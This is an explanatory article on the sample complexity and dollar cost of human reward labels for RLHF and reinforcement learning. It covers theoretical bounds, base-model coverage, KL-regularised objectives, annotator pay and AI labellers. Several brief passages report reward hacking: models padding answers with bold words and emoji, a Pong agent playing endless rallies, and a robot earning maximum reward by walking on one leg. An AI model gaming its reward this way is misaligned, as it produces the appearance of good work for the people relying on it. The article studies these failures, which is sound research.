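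### Why every learner needs that many labels

The matching lower bound uses a guessing game. Someone picks one of m answers at random, and the learner makes guesses and is told only whether each one is right. A wrong guess eliminates one candidate, so after l guesses the learner still hasn't guessed the answer with probability at least (m − l)/m.

Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu combine many such games into one task. Because w\* has length 1 and each unrelated choice of a token uses up ρ² of its squared length, the task can include about 1/ρ² unrelated choices. They give each prompt its own secret answer among 1/α candidates, which the base model writes equally often. A label for one prompt then gives no information about another, and the learner needs on the order of 1/(αρ²) labels, up to logarithms. They also show that it needs at least on the order of 1/(ρ²ε) prompts. The theorem assumes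 that ρ is below 1/N, so for long answers it covers only tasks with a small separation.

The constants are much better than in the tabular bounds. If only one of 50,000 tokens is in doubt per prompt, with ρ = 0.01 and ε = 0.05, the formula above gives 500 million labels, and the steps of the proof give a minimum of over 100 million.

The guessing argument counts reward labels, so it applies equally to a learner with unlimited computing power. They therefore understate the obstacle when they describe it as computational rather than statistical.

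### The base-model barrier

A real base model has a high probability of answering some prompts correctly and a near-zero probability on others. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu capture this variation with the likelihood quantile. The likelihood quantile at ε is the threshold that the base model's probability of a correct answer falls below on a share ε of the prompts. A learner that may fail on that share can ignore those prompts, so this quantile replaces α in the bounds (evaluated at slightly less than ε for the upper bound and slightly more for the lower).

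Suppose the base model is right once in 100 samples on 95 per cent of prompts and once in a million on 4.5 per cent. On the remaining 0.5 per cent it does no better than random typing. With ρ = 0.01, the formula for several labels per prompt gives:

| Permitted error | Probability that matters | Labels |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1 in 100 | about 1 million |
| 2% | 1 in a million | about 10 billion |
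| 0.2% | 1 in k^N | about 10,000 × k^N |

In the tabular bounds, dividing the permitted error ε by ten multiplies the number of labels needed by 100. Here, the first tenfold reduction multiplies it by about 10,000, and the second makes the target unreachable. This happens when ε is smaller than the share of prompts on which the base model is hardly better than chance.

More pretraining only partly solves this problem. Supervised training on n prompts with their correct answers brings the base model's error down to about 1/(ρ²n), up to logarithms. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu prove that, in the worst case, any base model trained this way still has a likelihood quantile of at most 1/k^N at every ε below 1/(32ρ²n). For ρ = 0.01 and n = 100,000, the supervised error is about 10 per cent, ignoring logarithms, and the bound applies to target errors below about 0.3 per cent. So once there are enough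 examples to make post-training efficient for some target error, supervised training alone has nearly reached that error.

The theorem shows that saving labels in post-training requires more examples in pretraining, but not that post-training is pointless in practice. It concerns examples from the same distribution as the later prompts, while developers pretrain on vast amounts of other text and often have few correct answers to the prompts they care about. It also allows the prompts to be unrelated, as in the guessing games.

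### Checking the answer token by token

Even a small chance of error on each token makes a long correct answer rare. If a base model gets each next token right 90 per cent of the time, it writes a correct 44-token answer about once in 100 attempts and a correct 131-token answer about once in a million.

If someone checks after each token whether everything so far is correct, as in the earlier ten-step task, the learner needs only about 131/0.9, or 146, checks to assemble the longer answer, rather than a million attempts. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu's bound for such process rewards replaces 1/α with N divided by the token-level probability. With ρ = 0.01 and ε = 0.05, this lowers the number of labels required from 10 billion to about 1.7 million. Even if the base model picks tokens uniformly at random, the learner needs only about Nk checks per answer, compared with k^N labels when only whole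 answers are labeled.

They also ran a simulation with answers of 128 tokens and 32 kinds of prompt. For four of these kinds, the base model's probability of a correct answer was below 10⁻¹². After 4,000 training steps with 1,024 answers each, rewards for whole answers did not improve the model on any of the four, while process rewards raised its average success on them. The checks came from a program with access to the right answer. A person can rarely say whether the first 30 tokens of an essay are "correct", so process rewards from human labels suit tasks with recognisable intermediate steps, such as proofs.

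### Penalising distance from the base model

The guessing games reward only an exact match, but most human judgements of text are more graded, and developers usually don't maximise the resulting reward without restraint. A model that does so may exploit errors in the learned reward. Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF*, mention models that fill their answers with bold words and emoji. The usual remedy is to subtract a penalty for moving away from the base model, so that the objective for a policy π becomes

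$$J_\beta(\pi)=\text{average reward of }\pi\;-\;\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\text{base}).$$

The best policy for this objective multiplies the base model's probability of each answer by e^(r/β), where r is the answer's reward, and rescales the results to add up to 1.

If the right answer earns a reward of 1, all others earn 0 and β = 0.1, the multiplier is e¹⁰, or about 22,000. If the base model gives the right answer once in 100 samples, its probability rises to 99.6 per cent. If the base model gives it once in a million, its probability rises to only 2.2 per cent, even if the learner knows the reward perfectly. Raising it from one in a million to 99 per cent requires lowering β to about 0.054.

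The coverage coefficient is the largest ratio, across answers, of the best policy's probability to the base model's. A small coefficient means good coverage. It is about 100 in the first case and 22,000 in the second. Because the penalty keeps the policy close to the base model, the base model has to cover only nearby policies. *KL-Regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* (2025) points out that this requirement is never stricter than covering all policies.

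### Few labels but many samples

Poor coverage doesn't always increase the number of labels needed. *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi, 2025) counts reward queries separately from answers sampled from the model. It assumes that the difference in reward between two answers to a prompt is a weighted sum of d features, such as accuracy and brevity. A label for a bad answer then helps to estimate the weights, and so the rewards of unlabelled answers, whereas in the guessing games it only ruled out that one answer.

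Whether the learner benefits depends on how it explores. A common method labels whatever the current model happens to write, and in the worst case the number of labels it needs grows with the coverage coefficient. Foster and colleagues describe an algorithm, SpannerSampling, that avoids this:

1. It draws many pairs of answers from the base model and asks for labels only when a pair differs in a way that earlier labelled pairs don't cover.
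2. It fits the weights to the labels, favours answers with a high estimated reward, and asks for labels on some of those. Where the first step left the estimate too uncertain, the algorithm disregards it.

If rewards differ by at most R, the number of labels is of order

$$\frac{R^2d^2}{\beta\,\min\{\varepsilon,\beta\}},$$

up to logarithms. For ten features, R = 1, β = 0.1 and ε = 0.01, this is 100,000 labels, whether the right answer appears once in 100 samples or once in a million.

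The number of sampled answers, however, grows with the coverage coefficient times the square of the number of labels. That gives 100 trillion answers in the example with one in 100, and about 200 times as many in the other. These are loose upper bounds, but some dependence on coverage is unavoidable. Foster and colleagues prove that in the worst case a learner must either sample about as many answers as the coverage coefficient, up to a limit set by β and d, or label at least an eighth of all possible answers.

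They also show, under a standard conjecture about hard computational problems, that no method that explores only with models of the form it is training can keep both the number of labels and the running time low. SpannerSampling avoids this limit by drawing many answers and filtering them before any are labeled. This suits a team that pays people by the label and has cheap computing, provided the team knows features in which the reward is linear. The algorithm doesn't extend to general neural networks.

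### What the faster rate refers to

For ε below β, the formula for SpannerSampling grows as 1/ε, while nearly all earlier counts for graded rewards grow as 1/ε². Zhao and colleagues prove the same improvement for general classes of reward functions, with both ratings and comparison labels. In both cases, ε is the shortfall in J_β, the reward minus the penalty, not the shortfall in reward alone.

An example with two answers shows why the rate improves. Suppose the base model writes both equally often, the first is better by 0.1, and β = 0.1. The best policy for J_β then writes the first answer 73 per cent of the time. A learner that overestimates the difference by 0.04 writes it 80 per cent of the time and loses about 0.0014 in J_β. If it halves its error to 0.02, it loses only about 0.0004. The loss shrinks roughly with the square of the error, which is inversely proportional to the number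 of labels. Without the penalty, the learner would always write the answer that seems better, so it would lose the full 0.1 if it ranked the two answers wrongly.

Zhao and colleagues give a lower bound on the number of labels proportional to

$$\min\left\{\frac{1}{\beta\varepsilon},\;\frac{1}{\varepsilon^2}\right\},$$

for ε below 1/256 and β below 1/4. With β = 0.1 and ε = 0.001, the two terms are 10,000 and 1 million. Both have the same further factor, a logarithm that measures the size of the reward class.

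Their algorithm labels answers from the base model, fits a reward, and then labels answers from the improved model. It achieves the faster rate, but the first stage adds a term D²/β², where D² measures how poorly the base model's answers reveal errors in the fitted reward on other answers. If an answer's reward is unrelated to all others, D² is at least one over that answer's probability under the base model. With β = 0.1, the added term is at least 10,000 for a one-in-100 answer and 100 million for a one-in-a-million answer, so for rare answers the base model's coverage matters far more than the faster rate.

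The penalty also has a cost in reward. In the example with two answers, even perfect knowledge leaves the model writing the worse answer 27 per cent of the time, and further labels don't change this. More generally, if the best answer has probability α under the base model, the definition of J_β implies that the shortfall in reward is at most

$$\varepsilon+\beta\ln\frac1\alpha.$$

This route guarantees a small shortfall in reward only if β shrinks along with ε. For a one-in-a-million answer, β must be at most ε/13.8 to keep the second term below ε. The smaller term in the lower bound is then 1/ε² again. A team can keep a moderate β if good answers beat bad ones by a clear gap, as in the case where 0.054 was enough, but not if it has to distinguish answers of nearly equal quality.

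### Measuring coverage

None of these theorems gives α or the coverage coefficient for a particular model and task, so a team has to measure them. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu estimated the likelihood quantile of the post-trained open language model Qwen3-8B and its base version on 500 mathematics problems, using 64 answers per problem. Qwen3-8B had higher quantiles than its base version over most of the range. On the hardest problems, both had an estimated probability of zero.

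They take this as a sign that post-training failed to extend the model beyond what the base model could already do. The measurement can't quite establish that, because a model that solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts will produce 64 wrong answers in a row 94 per cent of the time. An estimate of zero could therefore mean that correct answers are rare, not that they never occur. They also sampled with settings that exclude the least likely tokens, which hides some rare answers.

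If none of 300 independent answers to a prompt is correct, a team can conclude with 95 per cent confidence that α is below about 1 per cent. Showing with the same confidence that α is below one in a million takes about 3 million answers, none of them correct. In mathematics or coding, a program can check that many. If a person has to judge each answer, measuring such a small α takes more labels than finding the first correct answer does on average.

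## Turning a query count into hours and money

A count of labels becomes a cost once each label has a duration and a price:

$$\text{cost}=N\times k\times\frac{t}{3600}\times w\times(1+f).$$

Here N is the number of different questions, k is the number of answers per question, t is the time per answer in seconds, w is the hourly wage, and f is the cost of fees and reviewing as a fraction of wages. Because people disagree, k is usually above 1. The counts derived earlier for noisy labels already include these repeated answers. For instance, 305,000 is 61 answers to each of 5,000 questions, so tripling it for quality control would correct for the same disagreement twice.

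The table applies the formula to the running example at ten seconds per label, excluding fees. The $31 hourly rate is the average for people who train AI systems, according to *Så mycket tjänar läkare och jurister på att träna AI*, a Swedish news report in Dagens PS that cites a recruiter's summary of job-site data.

| What people supply | Labels | Hours | Cost at $31 an hour | Constants | Labels if ε is halved |
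|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A label at every step | 125 million | 347,000 | $10.8 million | Omitted | Four times as many |
| Noisy graded rewards | 12.5 million | 34,700 | $1.08 million | Omitted | Four times as many |
| Yes-or-no labels from an 80% reliable person | 305,000 | 847 | $26,000 | Included | The same |
| Yes-or-no labels, reward from a simple class | 11,000 | 31 | $950 | Omitted | The same |
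| Exact rewards | 5,000 | 14 | $430 | Included | The same |

One person working 2,000 hours a year would need 174 years to provide a label at every step, while exact rewards take two days.

The rows that omit constants can be far off. The 800,000 labels that were enough in the environment with graded rewards take 2,200 hours instead of 34,700. The guaranteed minimum of 15,600 episodes for a label at every step takes 433 hours. Including the theorem's logarithms raises the time for the simple reward class from 31 hours to 250, which is more than the 186 hours for voting with early stopping.

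So the two largest figures show how the required hours grow with accuracy, but they don't belong in a budget. Halving ε to 0.1 raises them to 1.4 million and 139,000 hours. The other rows don't change as long as answers are exact or the margin is fixed.

### Time, pay and disagreement

Some judgements take less than ten seconds, and others take far more. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), contractors took 3 to 5 seconds to compare two video clips of one or two seconds each. Judging text takes longer. In *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026), 21 people each judged 100 items for helpfulness and 100 for harmlessness, and a judgement took 56 to 57 seconds on average, with long pauses removed. When they also explained their reasoning aloud, the total rose to about six minutes. At 57 seconds each, the 305,000 yes-or-no labels would take 4,800 hours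 and cost $150,000.

Long answers to hard questions take even longer to compare. Annotators in *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025) needed 419 seconds to choose the better of two. Marking individual passages as well took only 9 per cent more time, presumably because they had already read the answers. A program then used those marks to build about ten training pairs per comparison instead of one. A team that pays annotators to read carefully should therefore consider asking them more than one question about each comparison, although the resulting pairs are not independent because they come from the same person.

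Platform fees and checking add to the cost of labelling. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), a study of hate speech in TikTok comments, paid people recruited through Prolific £9 an hour to label 5,000 comments. The wages came to £234 and Prolific's fee added a third, or £78, so each label cost 8.3 US cents. *MRMR* (2025) paid annotators at universities $7 an hour for questions in their own subjects. Each question took 10 minutes to annotate and another 4 to validate, which cost about $1.63 in total.

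Specialists cost far more. Dagens PS gives an average of $111 an hour at Mercor, which recruits professionals for AI developers, and $110 to $250 for doctors, compared with $12 to $25 for simple tasks across the industry. General work at Mercor, such as reviewing AI search results, pays about $50 an hour, according to *الراتب 1000 دولار في الساعة.. لماذا يخشى أصحاب هذه الوظائف من المستقبل؟*, a report in the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) describes advertisements offering attorneys that rate, but such advertisements are poor evidence of typical pay.

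The developer's bill also includes the recruiter's margin. According to Dagens PS, the recruiter Mercor had gross revenue at a rate of about $2 billion a year in June and pays contractors over $4 million a day. If it pays that much every day of the year, wages come to about $1.46 billion, and clients pay up to 37 per cent more than the contractors receive.

To choose k, a team needs the reliability of its labellers, and it can estimate this without knowing any right answers. If two people are each right with probability p and err independently, they agree with probability

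$$p^2+(1-p)^2.$$

An accuracy of 80 per cent therefore corresponds to agreement on 68 per cent of the questions. In *Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, 2026), two authors labelled the same 50 comparisons for each of two tasks. They agreed on 80 per cent of those about helpfulness, which gives an accuracy of 89 per cent, and on 60 per cent of those about summaries, which gives 72 per cent. At 72 per cent, the running example needs 109 labels per entry instead of 61. These estimates rest on only 50 comparisons per task, and any errors the two labellers share would make them look more reliable than they are.

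Paying more for accurate labellers saves money only up to a point. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, treats the choice of question and the choice of labeller as one design problem, because the information in an answer depends on both. Suppose a labeller who costs $12 an hour is right 60 per cent of the time, one who costs $31 is right 80 per cent of the time, and a specialist who costs $111 is right 95 per cent of the time. To settle one entry of the reward table, they need 541, 61 and 27 labels respectively. At ten seconds a label, that costs $18.00, $5.30 and $8.30, so the $31 labeller is the cheapest overall. The specialist needs fewer labels, but not few enough to offset the higher rate.

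### When checking takes hours

The price of a label is roughly proportional to the time a person needs to understand the behaviour. Christiano and colleagues found that people needed a while to understand even a very short clip, and that beyond this point the time grew in proportion to the clip's length. Longer clips helped the learner more per clip but less per frame.

The table below combines the times and rates above. The three hours in the last two rows are an assumption.

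| What the person judges | Time | Hourly rate | Price of one label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two clips of one or two seconds | 4 seconds | $12 | 1.3 cents |
| One chatbot answer | 57 seconds | $31 | 49 cents |
| Two long answers to a hard question | 419 seconds | $50 | $5.80 |
| A professional's piece of work | 3 hours | $111 | $333 |
| A piece of legal work | 3 hours | $400 | $1,200 |

At $333 per label, even the 5,000 exact rewards cost $1.7 million, and the 305,000 yes-or-no labels cost $102 million. A number of labels that is affordable for video clips can make a project too expensive when the agent drafts contracts.

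Developers respond by paying for work they can reuse. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese news report on people who train AI systems, describes a project in which several hundred contractors wrote example questions, each with an ideal answer and a detailed list of grading criteria. Each task took several hours, and other workers then reviewed it. If a list costs $333 and a program uses it to grade 1,000 attempts, the human work costs 33 cents per grade. The error in the grades then depends on whether the list covers everything that matters and how well the program applies it.

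### What experiments with few labels measured

Christiano and colleagues trained a neural network to predict rewards from comparisons of clips, while a standard reinforcement learning algorithm maximised the predicted reward. They collected new comparisons throughout training. On eight simulated robot tasks, an agent trained with 700 human comparisons per task nearly matched one that saw the true reward. On seven Atari games, with 5,500 comparisons per game, results were mixed. The agent beat the true-reward agent at the driving game Enduro but never got past the first level of Qbert.

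"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" also tested each task with a simulated labeller, a program that always preferred the clip with the higher true reward. On the robot tasks, human labels were between half as useful and just as useful as simulated ones. On the games, human labels often did about as well as 40 per cent fewer simulated ones. A team that plans from experiments with simulated labellers should therefore allow for up to twice as many human labels, and perhaps more on tasks that are harder to judge than a video clip.

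Five thousand human labels took about five hours, which came to $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with about $25 for the computing. At that price, there was little reason to reduce the number of labels further.

Lee, Smith and Abbeel (2021), in *PEBBLE*, reduced it anyway. Their agent first explored without any reward, so that the first clips showed varied behaviour, and the learner recalculated the rewards of all its stored experience whenever the reward model changed. With 1,400 comparisons, it matched an ordinary learner given the true reward on three walking and running tasks. Kong and Yang cite this work as an example of learning from few queries to a human, but a scripted teacher gave the answers in these benchmark runs. People, all of them authors of the paper, gave the answers only in smaller demonstrations, with 50 to 200 comparisons and at most an hour of human time. In one,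 a simulated one-legged robot learned a backflip from 50 comparisons, where Christiano and colleagues had used 900. Neither backflip was scored, so the comparison is rough.

### Why practice falls below the worst case

These tasks have continuous states, so a bound that grows with the number of states would be infinite. The learners needed few labels because the rewards were simple. According to Christiano and colleagues, the robot rewards were at most quadratic functions of the agent's observations. With 20 observed quantities, such a function has about 230 weights, and the formula dim²/m² with a margin of 0.3 gives nearly 600,000 labels. The learners used 700 comparisons, over 800 times fewer, although the two figures are only roughly comparable because the formula is for yes-or-no labels. The bound covers the hardest case in its class, and these tasks were probably much easier.

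People also gave more help than the theory assumes. In Enduro, they rewarded any progress towards passing another car, although the game gives no points until the pass is complete. For a four-legged robot, they were told to prefer clips in which it stood upright. Such answers show the learner which behaviour leads to reward later, so it has less to find out by trial and error.

The experiments also show less than a theorem would. The experimenters compared their agents with other learning algorithms, and nobody knows how far those algorithms are from the best policy. The backflip task had no reward to measure performance against.

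The probability of failure is just as uncertain. Christiano and colleagues ran each task once with human labels, and Lee and colleagues averaged ten runs per benchmark task. Even ten successes in ten runs would show only, with 95 per cent confidence, that the failure rate is below 26 per cent. Showing that it is below the running example's 10 per cent takes 29 successes in a row, and if people provide the labels, each run needs its own set.

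### Labels in current language models

Language model developers now work with far larger collections. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, assembled 40 million preference pairs and kept 26 million to train reward models. At 57 seconds per pair, judging all 40 million by hand would take 633,000 hours, nearly twice the largest figure in the cost table. Within the project, people verified labels only in a first stage of about a million pairs, and language models labelled many of those too, so people checked at most one pair in 40.

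They used those human labels in a way that resembles the active methods in the theory. In each of eight rounds, they tested the current reward model on human-labelled pairs, looked for unlabelled pairs similar to the ones it got wrong, and had language models label these after seeing human-labelled examples. They fetched fewer new pairs where the reward model had been confident and right.

The human workforce has grown as well. At $111 an hour, Mercor's daily payroll of $4 million buys about 36,000 hours of work, slightly more than the running example needs for noisy graded rewards. The industry can evidently afford worst-case query counts for a small problem, but its own problems are much larger, and workers spend much of this time writing tasks and criteria.

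### Reward models, AI labellers and automatic checkers

A learned reward model lets an agent use one label for many steps. Christiano and colleagues estimate that theirs reduced the human feedback needed by a factor of about 1,000. But the agent may find behaviour that the model overrates. When all comparisons came at the start of training, their Pong agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, and played endless rallies. Exploring first and labelling everything in one batch is therefore sound only if exploration has already produced the kind of behaviour that a good policy will show.

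A reward model with a high test score can still be inaccurate on a new task. One of Liu and colleagues' models scores 93.7 out of 100 on RewardBench, a standard test, but 73.4 on JudgeBench, which uses harder pairs. Querying the model again doesn't help, because it gives the same score each time, so its mistakes don't average out as independent human mistakes would.

Replacing human labellers with an AI, usually a general language model given instructions, saves nearly all of the wage bill. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, GPT-5.2 labelled almost 26,000 comments for $28, about a tenth of a cent each. For agents, *Dependency-Aware Reward Shaping for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) puts the cost of annotating 128 attempts at simulated household tasks at about 20 cents, or $40 for a training run of 200 such batches. Paying people to annotate the same run, at 57 seconds per attempt,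 would cost $12,600.

Banerjee and colleagues compared human and AI labels at equal cost. They estimate that a human preference pair costs $1.30, based on crowdworker costs in an earlier project, and that an AI-labelled pair costs one or two cents, including the cost of the text. For $1,000, a team gets 769 human pairs or about 98,000 AI-labelled ones. They trained three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters directly on the pairs, without reinforcement learning. With AI labels, most of the improvement came within the first few hundred dollars, then results levelled off or got worse. With human labels, the models needed 10,000 pairs, or $13,000, to become competitive on helpfulness. Two of the three overtook the best AI-label result on helpfulness, but none did on summaries.

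Training on a small human dataset could make a model worse. One model's summaries won 41 per cent of comparisons with reference summaries before training, 20 per cent after training on 230 human pairs, and 53 per cent after 12,000. Training on preferences inferred from Reddit votes also left all three models less helpful than they were without training.

These results probably overstate the quality of the AI labels somewhat, because another language model scored the finished systems. That scoring model agreed with each of the two human annotators on 66 to 78 per cent of comparisons, about as often as they agreed with each other. Banerjee and colleagues didn't check the model that produced the training labels against people in this way. They had it vote 32 times on each pair, and on helpfulness 92 per cent of the votes matched the majority. This shows that the model is consistent, but a bias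 towards long answers, for example, would affect all 32 votes.

A small human sample can expose such errors. If people judge 400 randomly chosen pairs that an AI has labelled, the team learns the rate of agreement to within about 5 percentage points. At 57 seconds each, this takes just over six hours and costs about $200. The people must do the judging themselves, which can be hard to ensure. A Mercor spokeswoman quoted in Mint's *Job seekers find a new source of income* acknowledges that the company has caught some contractors using AI to critique the AI.

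Automatic checkers cost almost nothing per label and return the same result every time. A program can test whether code compiles and prints the right output, which is why, according to 凤凰网, models improved so much at software through trial and error. No such test exists for a financial analysis or an advertisement. Where a checker does exist, it may reward the wrong behavior. Lee and colleagues trained a simulated two-legged robot on the benchmark's own reward function, and it earned the maximum score by walking on one leg. When they used 200 human comparisons instead, it walked on both. Collecting more data doesn't reduce a checker's errors, and a person may have to spend time finding them.

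### When another label is worth its price

A team that pays for labels as it goes doesn't have to decide in advance how many to buy. *Active Reinforcement Learning* (Krueger, Evans and colleagues, 2020) subtracts a price c for each label from the agent's reward. The ideal agent then buys a label only if the expected improvement in its later decisions is worth more than c. That value depends on how often the agent will use what it learns, so a label is worth more at the start of a long deployment than near its end.

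Calculating a label's value exactly is impractical even for a few actions, and the obvious shortcut of looking only one label ahead fails. Suppose a robot has two ways of folding, and people approved 11 of 20 folds made the first way and 9 of 20 made the second. One more approval would raise the second to 10 out of 21, or 48 per cent, still below the first's 55 per cent. The shortcut therefore gives that label a value of zero and no more labels are bought, although the second way may well be better.

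Krueger and colleagues instead estimate how many labels in a row it would take to change the agent's mind. If the runner-up has T labels and trails by Δ, their estimate is about

$$\hat m=2\,\bigl((T+1)\,\Delta\bigr)^2,$$

rounded up, and the agent goes on buying labels as long as c·m̂ is less than the expected loss from committing to the current favourite. (An adjustable factor on the loss makes the agent more or less willing to buy.)

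Here m̂ is 2 × (21 × 0.1)², or 9 labels, which cost $4.41 at 49 cents each. Committing now loses about 0.02 good folds per fold on average, by a normal approximation. If a good fold is worth 10 cents more than a bad one, the expected loss is $20 over the next 10,000 folds and $2 over the next 1,000. The team should buy more labels in the first case and stop in the second.

For a budget fixed beforehand, the worst-case rates give a rough guide. With B labels, A actions and T rounds, the loss in the bandit bound of Efroni and colleagues grows as T√(A/B). If one unit of reward is worth v dollars, the sum of the label bill and this loss is smallest when B is proportional to

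$$\left(\frac{vT\sqrt A}{c}\right)^{2/3}.$$

The team should buy a quarter as many labels if each becomes eight times as expensive, and four times as many if it will use the policy eight times as often. The total loss then grows as T^(2/3), the same worst-case rate that Krueger and colleagues give for bandits with paid labels, compared with √T when rewards are free to observe.

In longer tasks, some labels aren't worth buying at any price. Every game of chess begins from the same position, so a reward for reaching it can't affect the choice of policy. For each state-action pair, Krueger and colleagues estimate how much the average episode would improve if the agent knew the reward. They multiply this by the number of episodes left and divide by c, the cost of a label, to get the number of labels to buy. If knowing the reward is worth a tenth of a cent per episode and 10,000 episodes remain,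 the agent buys about 20 labels at 49 cents each, but none at $333.

They tested these rules only on very small problems. In a Y-shaped environment where most states were unavoidable, estimating the value of each label did better than labelling every state equally often. In a chain of ten states with a reward only at the end, the same method bought too many labels and did worse than simpler rules. When labels in the chain were expensive, an agent that never bought any did very well.
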